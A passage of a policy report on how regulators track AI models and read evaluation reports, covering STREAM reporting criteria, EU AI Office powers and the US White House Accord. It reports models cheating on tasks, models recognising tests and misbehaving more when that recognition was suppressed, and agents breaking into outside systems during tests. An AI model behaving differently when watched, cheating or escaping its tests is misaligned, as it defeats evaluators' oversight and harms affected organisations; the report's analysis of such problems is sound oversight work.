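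But the filing covers a service, and the company may change the model behind it. In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded a change to the details of only one of the more than 1,100 services already on file. Companies almost certainly updated far more models than that in those two months. If an application caused harm, an official could use its number to find the company responsible, but might have to ask the company which version of the model had been running.

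## Reporting the results of AI evaluations

Once officials know which model they are dealing with, they need to know what it can do, and a test score alone is a poor guide. In June 2026 METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it scored them another way. METR did not consider the figures robust.

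In September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models. If Astra's 99.9% were compared with a rival's score on the standard harness, the difference would reflect the harnesses as well as the models.

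### The conditions behind a score

A developer may test several versions of a model before releasing one, and each score applies only to the version that produced it. Scores also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user would get from the model, while a test with them off measures what someone could get by bypassing them. Turning safeguards off does not always raise the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions two of OpenAI's chemistry and biology tests in which the version with safeguards did better, perhaps because the training that removed the model's refusals also damaged its abilities.

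A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. An evaluator who reports the best of five answers will therefore publish a much higher score than one who reports the average. The best-of-five score is a better measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, provided the attacker can tell which answer is right.

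Evaluators often use another AI model to grade the answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. Automated graders also make mistakes, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders favoured answers from models in their own family.

Readers also need a human baseline to compare the score with. A model's 60% on a virology test means little without knowing what virologists score, how many took the test, and whether they had internet access and enough time. If the experts were hurried or unmotivated, the baseline will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

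Finally, a different set of questions would have produced a different score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on similar questions, is 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers would have an interval of about 79% to 92%, so its higher score is weak evidence that it is better. Evaluators would need roughly 600 questions to establish a four-point gap, or fewer if they compared the two models' answers question by question.

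### What the public institutes recommend

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, since other institutes were still linking to the draft in July.

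Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose one model always completes the same nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of completing each task. Both average 90%, but a user can learn not to give the first model the tenth task and can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the American draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the EU. The guide separates the scoring of answers, which should be the same for every model, from the prompts and settings that produce them. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompts to it, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another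 back. The evaluator should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The guide also recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a sample of answers.

The institutes have also run joint tests of models. In one exercise led by Singapore, they put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the automated grader's scores sometimes differed from those of the human reviewers. A safety score in English may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in Telugu or Kiswahili.

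### STREAM's 28 criteria

The draft guide and the network's document mostly concern how to run a test, while STREAM sets out what a developer should report about one. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, though it suggests that it would be easy to extend to cyberattacks and other risks.

Researchers from METR, Stanford and two organisations that work on AI risk, GovAI and SecureBio, started from a checklist that one of the researchers had written for judging such reports. Three of them expanded it independently and merged their drafts, and 23 outside experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the merged draft. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent reports, and the researchers reworded criteria in response to their feedback.

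| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the threat that the test concerns, with a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, agreement between graders |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and time limits |
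| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. A report earns half a point for a criterion if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it also gives all or most of the rest. On uncertainty, for instance, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and full credit also requires the number of times the evaluator ran the test. According to the paper, a report is insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion.

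Developers must also explain what conclusions a score could support. If a test is much easier than helping with a real attack, a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model has it. For full credit, the developer must state which scores would support each conclusion and whether it chose them before or after running the test. Otherwise it could dismiss a worrying result by deciding afterwards that the test was unimportant.

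All of this has to appear in one document so that readers don't have to assemble the evidence themselves. If a benchmark's designers have published human expert scores elsewhere, the developer must repeat them. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms in the report what it has seen.

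### One virology score, reported two ways

In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used an early version of the test for o3, a model released in April 2025, and had models pick one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer, which is harder, and when it tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how misleading the equal scores were, since they suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

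The table compares OpenAI's report with one that would come closer to STREAM.

| | OpenAI's report | A fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | One correct choice | One correct choice, with a note that the recommended format is harder |
| o3 | 59% | 59%, and 44% in the recommended format |
| o1 | 59% | 59%, and 35% in the recommended format |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval | A 95% interval for each score and the number of runs |
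| Human experts | Score given | Score given, with the experts' qualifications, time limit and answer format |
| Sample question | None | One question and answer, with dangerous details removed |

OpenAI could not have written the second version in April, because SecureBio published its recommendation later. The early version of the test also had slightly different questions, which may explain part of the change in scores. But the two formats lead to different conclusions about o3's progress, and a reader who saw only the first would have had no reason to suspect this. For another benchmark, on laboratory protocols, OpenAI had replaced multiple choice with written answers and explained the change clearly.

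### Three developers' reports compared

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and all three predated the standard. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The best figures for Claude and Gemini were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. Quality also varied within the o3 report, which met only 8 of 22 criteria for another test.

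Together, the three developers' reports partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria by the researchers' count, more than any one report met alone. For the virology test, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two companies gave human scores. Each company could therefore improve a good deal by copying the others. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or said specifically what results would have changed its conclusion.

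Google's Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. They disclose that the experts answered the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, so the chart overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts on that test.

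Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. The report gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts. The test was also too short to give a precise result, since a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and other people might score the same reports differently. The researchers did, however, send their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but three documents from one spring are not enough to establish that.

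### Results that software can read

A much broader audit followed in June 2026, when *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The team first had to deal with inconsistent model names, as derivatives regulators had with company names. One source might call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4", so their software links the variants to a single identifier.

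Benchmarks also had to be identified precisely. A report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" could refer to several tests. The database lists this score as accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one of the MATH family of benchmarks, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can therefore see whether two scores with the same label came from the same questions.

Much of the data arrives in a format called Every Eval Ever, which has fields for the evaluator's relationship to the developer and for settings such as the maximum answer length. Three widely used testing programs have converters for it, so evaluators do not have to fill in the fields by hand. Evaluation Cards combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. Technical readers see a list of blank fields, and others see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted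 during testing is not documented."

For 96.5% of the entries, the database lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. On the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. Only 1.8% of all combinations had results from more than one party. Where different organisations' scores on the same measure could be compared, the scores in 52% of the groups differed by more than the 5% the researchers allowed.

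These figures cover only what reached the database, and some developers may have published settings in documents that the software did not read. The 5% limit also does not account for chance. Even so, an official trying to confirm a developer's score would seldom find a second score to compare it with, and would rarely have the settings needed to produce one.

### Rules for evaluators, and for secrets

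An evaluator can fill in every field of a report without showing whether it was free to publish a bad result. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses this. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says that under it, it asks developers for a model as close as possible to the one they will release and another without safeguards, and discloses which it received. It says it may accept money to cover testing costs, but never on terms that depend on the results.

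Developers can read SecureBio's report before publication and ask for confidential business information to be removed. They cannot have unfavourable findings removed, and the report states whether any deletion affects its conclusions. Where it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer cannot quote its findings out of context. An authority would want similar terms whenever a company hires an auditor.

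Publishing some details of an evaluation would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of a biological evaluation among three audiences. The public would see the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies would also see the full threat model and the detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay with the developer, the evaluator and any agency that needed to act on them, at least until the developer had fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

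The Forum recommends publishing one sample question with the dangerous parts removed. The developers of o3, Claude and Gemini are all members, yet none of their three reports included one. The Forum's members and advisers could not agree on elicitation. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the brief leaves the details to the trusted group. STREAM's arrangement, in which an independent body reads the details and vouches for them, seems the best compromise, provided the body has enough staff to do this well.

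Under the tiers, how much a developer publishes can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but if the model has the ability, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This makes sense for security, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Officials can make up for this only if they receive fuller reports, such as the model reports that developers send to the European Commission.

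| Standard | Main users | What it makes uniform | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Evaluators | Steps in planning, running and reporting a test | Voluntary and apparently still a draft |
| STREAM | Developers and reviewers | Information in a report | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks |
| Every Eval Ever | Evaluators and databases | File format for results | Evaluators can leave fields blank |
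| Evaluation Cards | Readers | Names, and warnings about missing information | Depends on what others publish |
| AEF-1 | Independent evaluators | Access, funding and control of the findings | Leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator |
| Disclosure tiers | Developers and evaluators | Who sees which details | Preliminary, and limited to biology |

### A complete report on a bad test

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the test behind it is badly flawed. For example, if a test requires a model to save a file without specifying where, and the grading software checks only one folder, the score will partly measure how well the model guesses the location.

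The gap between laboratory and road emissions in Volkswagen's diesel cars was less innocent. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a set pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides of 0.043 grams per kilometre in the laboratory. On the road, according to the researchers' 2014 report, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit, so the instruments and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

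Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software could recognise the official test. The software relied on signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the emission controls only when it detected a test. The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly. More detail about its equipment and methods would not have exposed the deception, because the cars emitted more on the road.

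AI models can recognise tests too, without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave several models a mixture of test material and real conversations from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones may well be better at this.

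Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety check, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

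Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. An evaluator would see it break the rule in about 2% of tests. After 10,000 tests, the confidence interval would run from roughly 1.7% to 2.3%, far below the true rate. Running more tests would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 2%.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, though it may still recognise that it is being tested. SecureBio keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it does share, which would suggest that a developer had trained on the shared ones. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warns against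 reading too much into the early results.

The closest equivalent of the drive on ordinary roads would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of how it behaves with real customers. Developers hold those records, which contain private conversations, so an authority would need rules on who could examine them and how.

### Whether to fix the methods now

Tests that can go wrong in so many ways may be poor candidates for a legal standard. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that European and American regulators call for evaluation but avoid saying how to do it. The EU's AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without naming any. El Filali and Bedar see this restraint as recognition that detailed rules would be fragile and soon out of date. Benchmarks that once lasted for years now become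 too easy within months, and MMLU no longer separates the leading models. Tests of single answers also reveal little about agents, which may complete a long task once and fail it the next time.

A fixed method would also give developers a target to optimize for, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. The 1814 yield formula had a similar effect on Scottish whisky.

The usual reply is that an authority can standardise the report without prescribing the test. A developer that replaces an outdated benchmark can still state the number of questions, the model version, the settings and the uncertainty. Waiting also creates problems, as American regulators found when they received swap data in more than 70 formats.

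This reply works for officials who want to judge one model at a time. But if every developer chooses its own tests, officials could read a complete report on each model and still not know which is the most capable. They would need at least a few tests that every developer runs in the same way. To avoid understating any model's abilities, each developer could follow the example of the two scores for GPT-6 Astra and report one result from a common harness and another from the harness that suits its model best. The authority could replace the common tests as they become too easy but keep the same reporting fields from year to year.

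## What the European AI Office can require and read

The European AI Office can compel AI developers to hand over documents, but it lets them decide most of the content. One form has fixed fields. The two documents that matter most for safety only have to cover set topics, and each company describes its own tests in its own words. The Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal investigation.

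### One developer's deadlines

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that a model it is planning will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and wants to release it in the EU on 1 September. The AI Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. Its other deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document of July 2025 that turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Independent experts led the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the part on safety and security.

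| Document | Due in this example | Who can read it | When the developer must update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 15 March | Commission | It keeps counting compute after release |
| Safety framework | Final by 12 April, with the Office by 19 April | AI Office, unredacted | After a review at least every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes |
| Model Documentation Form | Complete by 1 September | AI Office and national authorities on request, and companies building on the model | When the model or its versions change |
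| Model report | 1 September | AI Office, unredacted | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |

Developers file these documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. The public may see either nothing or a summary of the framework and the model report.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety part, and Meta signed none of it. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and, under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, report how it intends to do so. Officials will therefore receive some reports that don't follow the Code's outline.

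### A form with fixed fields

Of everything the Office receives, the Model Documentation Form is most like the tables of a trade repository. Developers enter their legal name, the model's name and versions, its release date, and its number of parameters and amount of training compute to at least two significant figures. They tick boxes to show, for example, whether the model handles text, images or sound, and where its training data came from. They also write short descriptions of the model's design, the stages of training and the methods used to clean the data. Many of these descriptions have a suggested length, but developers choose what to put in them.

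Two of the fields would help officials trace a model. The developer must give evidence of the model's identity, such as a hash of its files or the web address of the service, and must name any general-purpose model it modified to make this one. If Cursor had filled in such a form for Composer 2, it would have had to name Kimi K2.5.

The developer keeps the completed form and sends the Office only the items it asks for. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that each item is marked to show whether it is meant for the Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Those companies receive their items without going through the Office. To search every form for models descended from Kimi K2.5, officials would first have to request the relevant field from every developer and give a legal reason for each request.

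The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also allows signatories to record the same information in another layout. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, so many of the altered copies of models on sites like Hugging Face will never have a form.

### A framework and a report in the developer's own words

The safety framework describes how the company manages risk across all its large models. In it, the company must define risk tiers and explain which safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, state who is responsible for what, and explain how outsiders such as governments can influence a decision to go ahead. Each new version of the framework needs a number, a date and a list of changes.

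In the model report, the developer describes a single model, gives its test results and safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. Every report must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer that has sent an interim version can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith.

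The developer attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the three public reports they examined, so officials should be able to judge a test better than the public can.

Two honest reports could still be hard to compare. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Developer A | Developer B | Can officials compare them? |
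|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹¹ | Yes |
| Training compute | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only roughly, because each figure may be off by 30% |
| Biological risk | 61% on a virology test | Biologists saw "little benefit" to beginners in a trial | No |
| Risk tier reached | Second of four | "High", on a scale of three | No, because each company defines its own tiers |
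| Next tier | In 12 to 18 months | 40% likely by the end of 2028 | Not without more information |

The Code allows both kinds of answer in the last row, since an estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. It calls for rigorous tests that bring out a model's full abilities, but it names no common tests and has no checklist as detailed as STREAM's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could turn the Code into a finished document. If several companies followed it, their frameworks would have the same layout, though their tiers might still differ.

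Independent evaluators could narrow the differences by testing several companies' models in the same way. The Code generally requires developers of these models to use such evaluators, except in cases such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. But the Commission has said that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Officials can therefore sort models by size and type and check that each report covers the four risks, but they can't use the reports to rank the models by how dangerous they are.

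### Powers since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the Office depended on developers' goodwill even for access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. It also reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its model Mythos without agreeing on access, although the British institute had already tested the model.

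Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and other information. A request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Office can then order the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

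Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission must wait longer to enforce the rules for those models.

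The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German technology site Heise. These environments would let officials run the same test on every company's model, which the written reports do not. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office.

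### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later date is probably when the requests were announced, since it was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

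The requests went to two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law and supply a summary of their training data. These companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the Office's informal talks. Enforcing a reporting duty by choosing recipients this way takes little work, because officials can see who hasn't published a summary without judging whether anyone's summary is accurate.

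The Commission did not say at first whom it had asked for information. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those asked. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

In November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and the Office was analysing the replies. She added that on 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

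*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A supervisor with a complete set of reports could have counted the incidents without asking. Common definitions and an identifying number for each incident would help, but they would not reveal an incident that a company had failed to notice or had thought was outside the rules. The latter may have happened with OpenAI and RubyGems.

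The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may be its best chance of hearing about such cases before journalists do.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

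Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers the tests in which the incidents happened. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers dispute how far that exemption extends. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, since its signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company has obeyed the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, the Office's powers will be weakest for models still inside the laboratory.

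### Too few people to read the reports

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. According to other reports, the unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 or 37 people. That unit struggled to recruit and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

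The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as under way, but Soares explains that the new posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks have called for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

One forecast suggests that between 103 and 306 models will pass the compute threshold by the end of 2028, which would give each of the 38 safety officials about three to eight to follow. Many will be versions of older models or will pose little risk, so officials need not study them all closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Standard reports that officials could compare quickly would make it easier to choose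 those companies, but long documents in each company's own words take experts a lot of time to read.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups make the related criticism that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. The test environments could help verify the test results but not the compute figures.

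### How Europe writes its technical standards

A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. The Act requires their makers to manage risks and keep the systems accurate and under human oversight, but it doesn't specify technical methods, which harmonised standards are supposed to supply.

The Commission first sends a request to a recognised European standards organisation. For AI, it sent one in May 2023 to two private bodies, CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. In Norway, a member of JTC 21 leads the group that collects comments on risk management, quality management and bias, according to his Digi.no article *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*. If the Commission accepts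 the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance then applies to the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards committee missed that deadline. The committee had begun work more than a year before the Act became law, while politicians were still changing the text. It also needed delegations from many countries to agree on matters for which engineers had few settled methods, such as how to measure a threat to fundamental rights.

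In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to postpone the duties. Virkkunen said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be ready before the rules applied, and denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The amendment became law in July 2026, days before the first duties would have begun.

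| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in a listed field, such as recruitment, education or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a toy or medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

American regulators had not waited with swaps, and received data they could not use. The EU may avoid that problem by waiting, but people whose job applications go through such software will get the Act's protection 16 months later. The Norwegian committee member advised companies to keep preparing, because the requirements had not changed.

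None of this postponed the duties of the developer in the earlier example. The Act also allows harmonised standards for large general-purpose models, and developers can rely on the Code until those standards exist. The experts finished the Code in about ten months. By the time of the amendment, the committee had already spent roughly two years longer than that on the high-risk standards. The comparison is a little unfair, because a standard on accuracy would have to be more specific than the Code, which lets developers choose their tests. Still, it shows that the EU had a faster way to get usable rules.

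### Should private bodies make these choices?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the standards were being written. CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and the complaint said that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests among the participants, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. Companies can more easily afford to send staff to years of meetings than charities or trade unions can, so a process open to everyone may still favour companies.

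*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a reply to the group's questions, defended the process by calling transparency a key principle of standard-setting and citing a code of conduct that all participants must respect and that officials remind them of at every meeting. There are also practical reasons to involve companies, because they know how their products work and the European Commission has few specialists of its own. The Interstate Commerce Commission likewise relied on the railways' accountants.

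But that commission issued the rules itself, and railways could challenge them in court. AI standards also involve policy choices, like those Henry Carter Adams saw in railway accounting. Engineers can say how to measure how often recruitment software wrongly rejects women and men, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference the law should tolerate. If a committee sets that figure, national regulators will initially presume that a company meeting it has obeyed the Act.

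In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing several harmonised standards, which are normally under copyright (Euronews, 2024). Two non-profit groups had asked to see them, and the Commission had refused. The ruling helps people read a finished standard, but not find out who argued for what while the committee was writing it.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint. The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026, and on 27 November she asked it to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing names and minutes would let outsiders see which interests were represented, but it would not settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The Act allows the Commission to write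 "common specifications" itself when suitable standards are missing or late, which could return some of those decisions to public officials. The Commission could reserve these specifications for limits that involve a political judgement and leave methods of measurement to the committee.

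## American audit commitments: the White House Accord and state laws

The EU delayed the legal duties in its high-risk rules until the standards were ready. In the United States, six technology companies promised in September 2026 to let outsiders audit their safety controls, although nobody had settled what the auditors should test or who was qualified to be one. In December the companies agreed on dates for hiring the auditors. The audit reports will go to the companies' directors, and no federal agency has a right to see them. A separate federal testing programme is voluntary and mostly secret, so the strongest duties to report to officials come from the states.

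### Four layers on one page

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that promises four layers of checks. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them hacking other systems | How well a control has to work |
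| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix problems | How independent the team is of the staff who build the models |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have it assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they test, and what they may see |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | What the committee must do about a serious problem |

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. Companies don't have to publish the audit reports. An auditor could tell the directors about a dangerous fault, and they could delay a release because of it, without any official learning of the fault.

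The Accord also covers a different group of companies from the EU's Code of Practice. Amazon and Microsoft have both signed the Code, but Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta signed the Accord but no part of the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use an outside evaluator, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

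President Biden obtained voluntary promises from many of the same companies in 2023, including one on outside security testing. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes a review by MIT Technology Review a year later, which found some progress on cybersecurity and on testing models for weaknesses. The review also found that the companies had more to do on publicly reporting their models' capabilities and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. It is unclear how much of the progress was due to the pledge. The weaker areas were among those that would have helped outsiders check on the companies, which is a poor sign for the Accord because it leaves disclosure to them.

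### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

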